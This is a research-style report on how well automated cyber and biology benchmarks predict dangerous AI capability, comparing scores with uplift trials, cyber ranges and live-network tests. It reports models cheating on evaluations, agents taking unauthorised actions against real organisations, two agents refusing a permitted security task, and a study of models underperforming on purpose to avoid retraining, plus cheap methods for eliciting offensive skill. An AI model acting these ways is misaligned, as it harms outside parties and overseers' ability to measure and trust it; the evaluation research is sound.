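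*What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security) describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges. 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted at least one challenge. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less skilled teams had weaker results.

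Teams chose whether to enter with an agent, so the contest can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the kind of team that uses it. An elite team that brings its own agent may be unusually good at automation. NeuroGrid teams also had to direct an agent, which takes skill, while the novices in Che and colleagues' experiment received finished code. RAND's second study suggests that directing an agent takes less skill than it used to, at least on exercises without defenders.

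Models can also help defenders. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), a study of 58 people, found that participants raised fewer false alarms about fraudulent emails and missed fewer intrusions when they worked with a language model. The uplift figure from a trial that measures only attackers may therefore overstate the change in actual harm.

### Short tasks and the 32-step range

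Capture-the-flag tasks can also be compared with cyber ranges. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI soon received a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

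The table sets these results beside scores on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, as the news site The Decoder reported them.

| Model | Expert capture-the-flag tasks (%) | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 16 | none |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | below 16 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
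| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 68.6 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

AISI's first post reports 73% for Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, rather than 68.6%, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

The short tasks and the range gave roughly the same ranking of models. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview scored about the same on the short tasks and did equally well on the range, while GPT-5.4 was well behind on both. An evaluator choosing one of these models for further assessment could reasonably have relied on the short-task scores.

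But the short tasks didn't predict that a model would suddenly start finishing the range. Scores on them rose from about 50% to about 70%, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten attempts. The length of the attack partly explains this jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 96.3% per step, it will finish 30%, and at 98.4%, 60%. The steps of a real range differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so these figures don't describe Mythos Preview, but they show how a small gain on single tasks can double the number of complete attacks.

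Anyone extrapolating from earlier short-task results would also have underestimated later ones, and probably the range results as well. AISI measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends.

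By then the short tasks were close to saturated. Six of them take human experts at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task, far fewer than on the range.

The rise from 3 to 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts could be chance, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range on which the earlier one had failed, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

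Before these results, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, since AISI had tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. A model that finishes 3 attempts in 10 is still unreliable, but an attacker may not need reliability. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

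A range is still an automated test, so comparing it with capture-the-flag tasks shows how well one automated test predicts another. Range results can't replace the costly assessment in an error table. AISI's ranges also start after the attacker has gained access to the network, have no active defenders and don't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell from them whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

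Automated scores may also be wrong because models cheat, which only a reader of the transcripts would notice. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that obtains the hidden string through a flaw in the test gets full marks without doing the intended task. Its score then overstates the skill the task was meant to measure, although finding the flaw may also require some hacking ability.

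### What outside experts made of Mythos Preview

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of organisations the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the organisations' reports with the model's scores on about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It is one of the few sources that present automated results and expert judgements of the same cyber model together.

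Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is working out how to use a known weakness. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. When Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into an index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

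Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. According to Epoch AI, some of them were looking at results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others were relying on benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum, so the gap hardly showed. Newer, harder tests made it visible. A cut-off on a saturated benchmark would still have flagged both models, but an evaluator could not have told from the scores which one needed more urgent attention.

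Scores vary more on one of the harder tests, in which a model must complete attacks from beginning to end. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and its successor Mythos 5 completed 36.7%, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. Models that score zero may still differ greatly in ability, because the test gives no credit for partial progress.

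Epoch AI found no unsaturated source-code benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so the main evidence is expert reports, which conflict. The browser developer Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of weakness. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of security testing in under three weeks. In curl, a widely used software library, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools.

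Much of the disagreement probably comes from how thoroughly the software had been checked beforehand. The maintainers of curl had already searched it with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. An expert's verdict on a model therefore depends on which software the expert has it examine, just as a benchmark score depends on the questions.

The amount spent on running the models also makes the reports hard to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and an older model might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same spending. To measure how much better the newer model is, experts would need to run both models on the same code with the same budget.

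The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a weakness may be easier than finding it in a large program, so the claim doesn't show that the small models are as useful as Mythos Preview. But if they are good at finding weaknesses but poor at exploiting them, a screen made up of exploitation tasks would rate them as low-risk, even though they might be valuable to a skilled attacker who could write the exploit without help.

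### Professionals and agents on a university network

Lin and colleagues came closer to a real attack by testing ten security professionals and a group of AI agents on a working university network with about 8,000 computers and other devices. They paid each professional $2,000 to look for weaknesses for up to ten hours, and gave the AI agents the same job. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty plus points for severity, which ranged from 1 for a trivial weakness to 8 for a critical one.

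An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work on separate targets at the same time. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the work they supervised. The researchers also tried several existing scaffolds, including CyAgent from the Cybench project.

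The table compares the agents' results on the live network with their Cybench scores.

| Scaffold | Model | Cybench (%) | Live-network score | Rank among 15 people and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixture, with Sonnet 4 for individual jobs | – | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | – | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent | Sonnet 4 | 35 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9 | 19.4 | 15 |

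Cybench scores predicted the live-network results poorly. GPT-5 scored almost the same on Cybench with the ARTEMIS and CyAgent scaffolds, and the small difference is consistent with solving 18 tasks instead of 17. On the live network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. It beat five of the ten professionals with ARTEMIS and none with CyAgent.

With CyAgent, GPT-5 was 11 points ahead of Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly behind it on the network. This reversal is weak evidence, because the researchers ran each agent only once and one more finding could have changed the order. The large difference between scaffolds is stronger evidence.

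How long each agent kept working probably explains much of that difference. The Codex agent stopped after less than 20 minutes and the CyAgent agents after less than two hours, but ARTEMIS worked through the full ten hours that the researchers scored. Its designers didn't expect the scaffold to help on Cybench, because it adds planning and organisation, not security knowledge. Cybench's short puzzles seldom require an agent to track dozens of possible targets.

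Three other agents scored zero. Claude Code and a scaffold called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled at an early stage. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models as Claude Code and MAPTA without any refusals, so those two zeros reflect how the researchers ran the models more than what the models could do.

Nearly half of the findings that ARTEMIS submitted with GPT-5 were invalid, as were 18% of those from the mixed version. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious vulnerability that 80% of the professionals found. When the researchers later gave it hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once.

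The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, which made the test easier. A normal security test lasts one or two weeks, so the professionals may have had less time than they needed. With ten people, one network and one run per agent, Lin and colleagues didn't have enough data for meaningful significance tests.

Even so, the result is the closest thing to a false negative in the published cyber comparisons. An evaluator who cleared every model that scored below 50% on Cybench would have cleared GPT-5 with either scaffold, yet GPT-5 with ARTEMIS outperformed half of a group of professionals on a real network. Whether this result is a false negative depends on whether the ability to find weaknesses on a network whose staff are cooperating is dangerous enough to matter.

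### Attacks outside the tests

Real incidents provide evidence from outside the tests that evaluators design. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted what it describes as a state-sponsored espionage operation. The attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into targets around the world with little human involvement.

Someone reading the automated scores of the period could easily have concluded that such an operation was out of reach. Lin and colleagues point out that leading models scored around 50% or less on Cybench and two other cyber benchmarks while attackers were already using AI successfully. The Claude models in their Cybench list scored between 35% and 55%. AISI estimated that, under its low token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period, would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take an expert up to 16 minutes.

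But a 16-minute limit on single tasks doesn't limit the length of a campaign. Anthropic says the most dangerous users stand out for the software they build around a model to link separate stages of an attack with little human input. An operator who divides a long job into short pieces only needs the model to be reliable on each piece. Even if the benchmark scores were accurate, they didn't rule out someone using the models for a large operation.

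The incident doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without Claude. A state-sponsored group probably already had skilled staff. Incidents are also known only when someone detects them, and nobody has counted the attackers who tried a model and gave up. A single incident can therefore show that a reassuring interpretation of a score was wrong, but not how often such interpretations are wrong.

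MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that AISI ran 122 cyber tests with open internet access between 25 and 28 July 2026, and that in 10 of them agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run with its cyber safeguards switched off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project.

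Earlier range results had shown that models of this class could carry out an attack when directed to. They couldn't show whether an agent would leave outside targets alone, because a sealed range contains none. A screen that scores only capability might correctly flag such a model without warning of this behaviour, and might pass a less capable model that behaved the same way. In the July case, a human reviewer recognised the code as harmful and rejected it. AISI's ranges don't include this kind of defence.

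## Why a low score can hide a dangerous capability

On the university network, GPT-5 did nearly three times as well with one scaffold as with another. Automated scores can depend just as much on how evaluators run the model. A model that scores below the cut-off may lack the dangerous skill, or the test may have failed to bring it out.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A model scores below its real ability when evaluators use too little elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, calls this shortfall an elicitation gap. It argues that a score published without elicitation details describes only a test configuration.

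*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a large gap between a model's score in a basic set-up and its score in improved ones. The team, at Palisade Research, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 85 capture-the-flag tasks from InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level benchmark. In the basic set-up, the model could take ten actions per task and saw at most 500 characters of each command's output. Agents often found the hidden string but ran out of turns before submitting it. The researchers then allowed more attempts, and later had the model plan and reason before acting, with more software and more turns. The 60% cut-off in the table is invented.

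| How GPT-4o took the test | Tasks solved (of 85) | Score (%) | Result with a cut-off at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to 10 actions | 26 | 31 | Cleared |
| Ten attempts, up to 10 actions each | 43 | 51 | Cleared |
| Five attempts, up to 30 turns each, better prompts and tools | 79 | 93 | Sent on for assessment |

The model was the same in all three rows, so elicitation alone moved it across the cut-off. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o only in the basic set-up would have badly underestimated its skill at these tasks. The tasks are exercises for teenagers, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4o was dangerous.

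Some of the choices that changed the agent's score had little to do with hacking. With a stronger model doing the planning, the agent solved 81 tasks. Without a feature that made GPT-4o return its commands in a fixed format, it solved 73. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could easily mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

A single-attempt score also can't show how much a model would gain from more attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each task. Both average 10% on a single attempt. With ten attempts per task, the first still solves 10%, but the second solves about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

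An attacker may be able to raise a model's performance well above its benchmark score for little money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how far someone could improve an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, without outside help. On average, the model solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks in a single attempt. With the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, they raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

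The most effective method was to have the model read its last failed attempt and write advice for the next one, which worked better than simply retrying. A little further training on 33 successful runs from other tasks in the same benchmark also improved the model's results on the test tasks. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

Whether a screen should count repeated attempts depends on the target. An attacker who has copied an encrypted file can try to open it as often as they like, while a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found the largest gains where the attacker could start over. A score based on many attempts would overstate the danger for a target that allows only one.

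Better elicitation doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a model below the company's High level in both areas. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger version of gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A score that stays low after such training is much better evidence of safety than a low score from a single quick test.

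### Token limits that stop a model too early

For cyber tasks, some of the largest gaps between score and capability measured in 2026 come from token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the company Irregular, reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. The success rate rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each doubling of the limit.

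AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens raises the success rate by the same amount, that amount is about 5.4 percentage points, and the model would reach a 20% cut-off at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would find the model below the cut-off and clear it.

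A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, estimates the task length that models can complete 80% of the time under different token limits. For the leading models, it was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step range, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

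Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Over the past year of releases, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper with the higher token limit. Even if a higher limit made little difference for models tested in early 2025, evaluators can't assume the same of a 2026 model.

Saving money is a weak reason to keep the limit low. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit averaged about $10 each. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, a tiny fraction of what a large volunteer trial costs.

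The clearest sign that a test's token budget was too small is a score that was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues saw this on capture-the-flag tasks for all ten models they studied, even at 50 million tokens. In AISI's earlier tests on its cyber ranges, Mythos Preview was also still improving at the 100-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one. A low score is more reassuring when it has levelled off, as Sonnet 4.5's did, though a better scaffold might still raise it.

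Running out of tokens is a weaker sign of hidden capability. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but its score barely rose as its budget grew towards 2.5 million tokens, so it may have been using tokens without making progress. However, AISI's results suggest that some gains appear only well beyond that limit. *Beyond Success Rate* likewise found that Cybench scores rise with spending, but far from uniformly.

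The evidence for biology is weaker. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only about 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 8 points when the model received no feedback. Even this overstates the benefit, because the researchers gave credit if any of the model's submitted answers was right, and a real user wouldn't know which one to trust.

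AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work. A model can run an exploit and see whether it works, but it can't check advice about growing cells without a laboratory. Token limits therefore probably cause more missed capabilities in cybersecurity tests than in biology knowledge tests, although none of these benchmarks is devoted to laboratory biology.

### Refusals marked as wrong answers

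A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. If the marking program scores the refusal as zero, the score mixes the model's ability with its tendency to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on Long-Form Virology, which lowered their average for four models. If two models refused everything and the other two scored 80%, the average would be 40%, even though none of the four scored close to that.

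For a screen, the effect on a single model matters more. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 45%, and a screen that clears models below 60% would clear it. On the questions it answered, it scored 75%. Without refusals, it could score anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Readers can't work out this range if a report gives only the 45%.

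Leaving refused questions out of the score only partly solves the problem, because models are most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, and the remaining ones may test ordinary biology. The best remedy is to test a version of the model without refusal training or other safeguards, as Anthropic did in its weapon-planning trial. Outside evaluators often can't get such a version, but they can still report the number of refusals separately.

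Developers should test a model without its safeguards, even though the public will use it with them, because safeguards don't always hold. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty with the safeguards, and the researchers point out that an obvious refusal may prompt a determined user to look for another route. If a developer clears a model because it refuses, and then also cites the refusals as a safeguard, it counts the same protection twice.

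McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were active during a test and how the evaluators adapted to them. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects limited ability, weak elicitation or active safeguards.

### Conditions that the test leaves out

A test that scores a single reply leaves out the conversation a user could have with the model. Zhang and colleagues recorded their novices' best answers every 30 minutes. On most benchmarks, the scores of novices with models improved over time, while the scores of those without hardly changed. Even so, Humanity's Last Exam was the only test on which a single reply seemed to understate what people could achieve, and the evidence there was limited.

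Leaving out tools and intermediate steps can have a much larger effect. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tested whether models could exploit short pieces of code in a single turn, and they did badly. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, built an agent for the same exercises. Turtayev and colleagues report that scores rose from 5% to 100% on one type of exercise and from 24% to 76% on another.

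Screens also usually test one model at a time, whereas attackers can combine several. Palisade's agent solved 79 tasks when GPT-4o planned for itself and 81 when OpenAI's o1-preview did the planning for it. GPT-4o had left only six tasks unsolved, so there was little room for a larger gain. On harder tasks, two models that each score below a cut-off might exceed it together, and a screen that tests them separately would clear both.

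The effect of a skilled user is harder to measure. In the robot experiment with ABC-Bench, a person seems to have got some failed scripts working just by passing on error messages. An expert could also spot a wrong assumption or break a problem into parts that the model can handle. The trials so far have mostly given people leading models, so it is unknown how much expert help would raise the results of a model below the cut-off.

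Evaluators could check whether a low score hides a dangerous capability by having a specialist correct one mistake in each of a sample of failed runs and letting the model continue. If many of the runs then succeed, the original score understated what a skilled user could achieve with the model. But a good enough correction supplies the missing skill itself, which makes the model's own contribution hard to identify. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments partly for this reason.

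### Faulty tasks and answer keys

Some benchmark tasks are impossible. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF. Seven needed outside servers, several of which had shut down, two included images a text-only model couldn't see, and one lacked a necessary file. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks and corrected the answer format of another.

If 15 of 100 tasks are impossible, a model that solves 60% of the others scores only 51% on the full set. With a cut-off of 55%, the model would be cleared on the full set but not on the working tasks alone. This error is small compared with the elicitation gaps, but it can change the result for a model near the cut-off.

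All-or-nothing marking makes errors in the answer key lower scores more. If the key mislabeled 2% of the statements in a test like the Virology Capabilities Test, about 18% of ten-statement questions would contain at least one error, and a model that judged every statement correctly would get no credit for those questions.

Evaluators should check by hand for errors in tasks that every model fails, including much stronger ones, and in questions where experts reject the official answer. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain how they created their marking criteria and checked their quality, which would help outsiders judge how common such errors are.

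Faults can also raise scores. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without working on the tasks, it still got nine right. Some of those answers were probably easy to guess, but the researchers also suspect that part of the benchmark had appeared in the models' training data. If evaluators remove broken tasks from a screen without checking for memorised answers, the scores could therefore be too high.

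### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also score low on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes how a model that recognised a test of dangerous capabilities might underperform to avoid retraining or extra safeguards, and studies this possibility in a simulated biosecurity test.

This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that any of the models compared so far scored low deliberately. An experiment designed to study concealment can show that it is possible, but not how often released models do it. A model may be hiding a capability if it does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills, or if it improves abruptly after light training. Refusals or an awkward answer format could also explain either pattern.

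### What a generous test and a low cut-off can fix

Evaluators can avoid the problems with elicitation, refusals and faulty tasks by allowing many attempts and tens of millions of tokens, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and removing broken tasks. They could also try to set the cut-off low enough to allow for any remaining gap. The gains that Wei and colleagues found cost less than $36, so evaluators have little excuse for leaving them out of a test meant to catch dangerous models.

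A low cut-off is less reliable without the generous test. To flag GPT-4o from its single-attempt score, the hypothetical 60% cut-off would have to be lowered to about 30%. A margin based on older models may be too small for newer ones, which gain more from a large token budget. If a model refuses every question, it scores zero, so no cut-off above zero would flag it.

Neither remedy fully covers the conditions that involve people. Evaluators can automate a longer conversation or combine two models, but a program can't easily imitate a specialist who notices an error and knows how to fix it. Lowering the cut-off helps only if the model's score alone at least weakly predicts what that specialist could do with the model.

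Both remedies can also fail if a model deliberately underperforms. Giving it more attempts and tokens doesn't help if it avoids succeeding, and a model that can keep its score below one cut-off may be able to keep it below a lower one. Further training may reveal the ability, but *Exploration Hacking* warns that a model might resist that training too.

A test before release also can't include methods that people invent afterwards. Palisade's scores rose over weeks of work on models that were already available. If something similar happens with a model that a developer hosts, the developer can retest it and restrict access, but a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

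## What false-negative rate the comparisons imply

Calculating a false-negative rate requires deciding which benchmark scores count as safe and which red-teaming or uplift results count as dangerous. The studies described so far used different tests, tasks and definitions of danger, so combining them requires applying one rule to all of them. Any such rule is partly arbitrary, and with so few cases, a small change to it can change the rate.

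### A rule for the count

In biology, a model counts as cleared here if it scores below the expert average of about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic used this cut-off, and all six Claude models compared earlier took the test. A model counts as dangerous if people using it scored at least twice as high as people with only the internet, or if PhD-level biologists using it wrote protocols that averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Before its Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had registered nearly identical thresholds as important signals.

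In cybersecurity, a model is cleared if it solves fewer than 50% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. It counts as dangerous if it at least doubles what people complete in a trial, if it outperforms at least half of a group of professionals on a working network, or if outside experts rate it equal to skilled specialists.

Each case is one model, or a group of models if volunteers could switch between them. If a model has several results, the most alarming one counts. This makes the rule more likely to find danger, in line with SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, which argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk is far worse than a false alarm. A comparison is undecidable if either the score or the assessment is missing.

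In this count, a model can be labeled "dangerous" for doubling the score of a written plan, even though that result doesn't establish that anyone could carry out the plan. The rule also doesn't adjust for the size of the trial, so some of the classifications in the tables are provisional.

### The biology count

| Model or group | Score against the cut-off | Result of the costly assessment | Verdict at face value |
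|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Above | Uplift of 1.53 and 1.32 times | False alarm |
| Sonnet 4 | Above | Uplift of 1.70 times | False alarm |
| Opus 4 | Above | Uplift of 2.53 and 1.82 times | Agreement |
| Opus 4.5 | Above | Uplift of 1.97 times, 5.8 critical failures | False alarm |
| Opus 4.6 | Above | 6.6 critical failures | False alarm |
| Mythos Preview | Above | 4.3 critical failures | Agreement |
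| Models in the written trial by Zhang and colleagues | Probably above | 4.16 times more accurate (odds ratio) | Agreement |
| Models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Probably above | Completion 0.79 times as high | False alarm |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No matching score | Precautionary classification, no trial | Undecidable |
| o4-mini-high with a robot | No matching score | Three successes in three attempts | Undecidable |
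| Nine other studies | No matching score | No confirmed uplift in biology | Undecidable |

The comparisons produced three agreements, five false alarms, no misses and eleven undecidable cases. The screen flagged all three models or groups that count as dangerous, so the observed false-negative rate is 0 of 3.

Six of the nine studies in the last row are the RAND and OpenAI trials of written plans, Esvelt's trial on mirror bacteria, the Los Alamos pilot and Amazon's two assessments. Gupta and colleagues list the other three: a 2023 classroom exercise without a control group, a trial of Anthropic's Claude 3 with 30 experts, and an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people. Their list gives the results of these studies but no benchmark scores for the models.

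An evaluator who still has access to the older models could settle some of these cases by running today's tests on them. GPT-4 and Claude 3 would be especially useful, because they may well score below the expert average. Epoch AI calls a poor benchmark score a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, and a good score ambiguous. The biology table can't test the claim about poor scores, because it contains no model known to have scored below the cut-off.

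### The cyber count

| Model or group | Score against the cut-off | Result of the costly assessment | Verdict at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Treated as below, since every attempted exploit failed | Novices completed 22% more phases | Agreement |
| Sonnet 4, working alone | Below (35%) | Beat none of ten professionals | Agreement |
| GPT-5 | Below (46% to 49%) | Beat five of ten professionals | Miss |
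| Mythos Preview | Above (69% to 73%) | Experts disagreed, but Mozilla rated it equal to elite researchers | Agreement |
| Five models in RAND's trial | Two below, three without a matching score | 18 points more novices finished the easiest exercise | Undecidable |
| Claude in the espionage operation | Claude models of the period scored 35% to 55% | Real misuse, no assessment | Undecidable |
| Five other studies | No matching score | Various | Undecidable |

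Benchmark scores agreed with the red-teaming or trial results in three cases, missed one dangerous model and raised no false alarms. Seven other cases are undecidable. Only GPT-5 and Mythos Preview count as dangerous, so the false-negative rate is 1 of 2, or 50%. One of the three cleared models that someone assessed was dangerous, so the false omission rate is 33%.

The "five other studies" are the experiment with AI-written attack code, the NeuroGrid contest, RAND's agents running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the mixed version of ARTEMIS, and *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026). The last tests how close AI assistance brings a novice to the results of people who attempted a national hacking challenge. It measures performance on capture-the-flag tasks, so it could not show whether a screen made of such tasks predicts anything else.

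The observed false-negative rate of 50% depends on a single miss, GPT-5, and either of two small changes would reduce it to zero. GPT-5 was one solved task short of the screen's 50% cut-off, so the screen would have flagged it if it had solved one more. It also beat exactly half of the professionals, so it wouldn't count as dangerous if the rule required a model to beat more than half.

### How little a count of zero rules out

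No misses among three dangerous models sounds reassuring, but a poor screen could easily produce the same record. Suppose a screen clears a share *f* of all dangerous models. The chance that it flags one dangerous model is 1 − *f*, and the chance that it flags all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

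Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a particular harm. In one example, up to 31% of patients on an existing drug have hearing loss, and researchers want to rule out treatments with a rate that high. If seven patients try a treatment and none has hearing loss, the researchers can rule out that rate with 90% confidence, but they can't conclude that the treatment is harmless. Carter and Woolson also cite an earlier warning that finding no false negatives in a small study of a diagnostic test can create unreasonable optimism.

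| Dangerous models, all flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-negative rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

The screen missed none of the three dangerous cases in the biology comparisons, which is compatible with a false-negative rate anywhere from 0% to 63%. It missed one in the cybersecurity comparisons, for which the corresponding exact method gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 1% to 99%.

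*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how much a clean result on an AI safety test should change someone's mind by comparing how probable that result would be if the risk were high and if it were low. Kaur applies the method to harmful replies to test prompts, but it works equally well for models that a screen might miss. Suppose one person thinks the screen misses half of all dangerous models and another thinks it misses a tenth. Three clean results would occur 12.5% of the time under the first view and 73% under the second, so they favour the second view by a factor of nearly six. If the two estimates were a fifth and a tenth, the factor would be only 1.4. The biology record is therefore fair evidence against a very bad screen, but it can hardly distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

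Even this assumes that evaluators would have assessed the three cases whatever their scores, which is doubtful.

### A stricter rule and a looser one

A stricter rule counts a model as dangerous only if it crossed a threshold for serious concern that its assessors had set in advance. No model in either table did. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 fell short of the thresholds Anthropic had set for them, and Mythos Preview fell short of the stricter one that applied by the time of its trial. The trial by Zhang and colleagues and the university network test measured performance but had no such threshold. With no dangerous models, the false-negative rate has a denominator of zero and cannot be estimated.

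Under a looser rule, a model counts as dangerous if people did any better with it on a trial's main outcome, if its developer applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, or if attackers used it in a real operation. The professional comparison for the live network stays the same. A model counts as cleared if any automated test with a known cut-off would have cleared it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 then become misses because they scored poorly on scientific figures in LAB-Bench, and GPT-5.3-Codex becomes a miss because of ProtocolQA.

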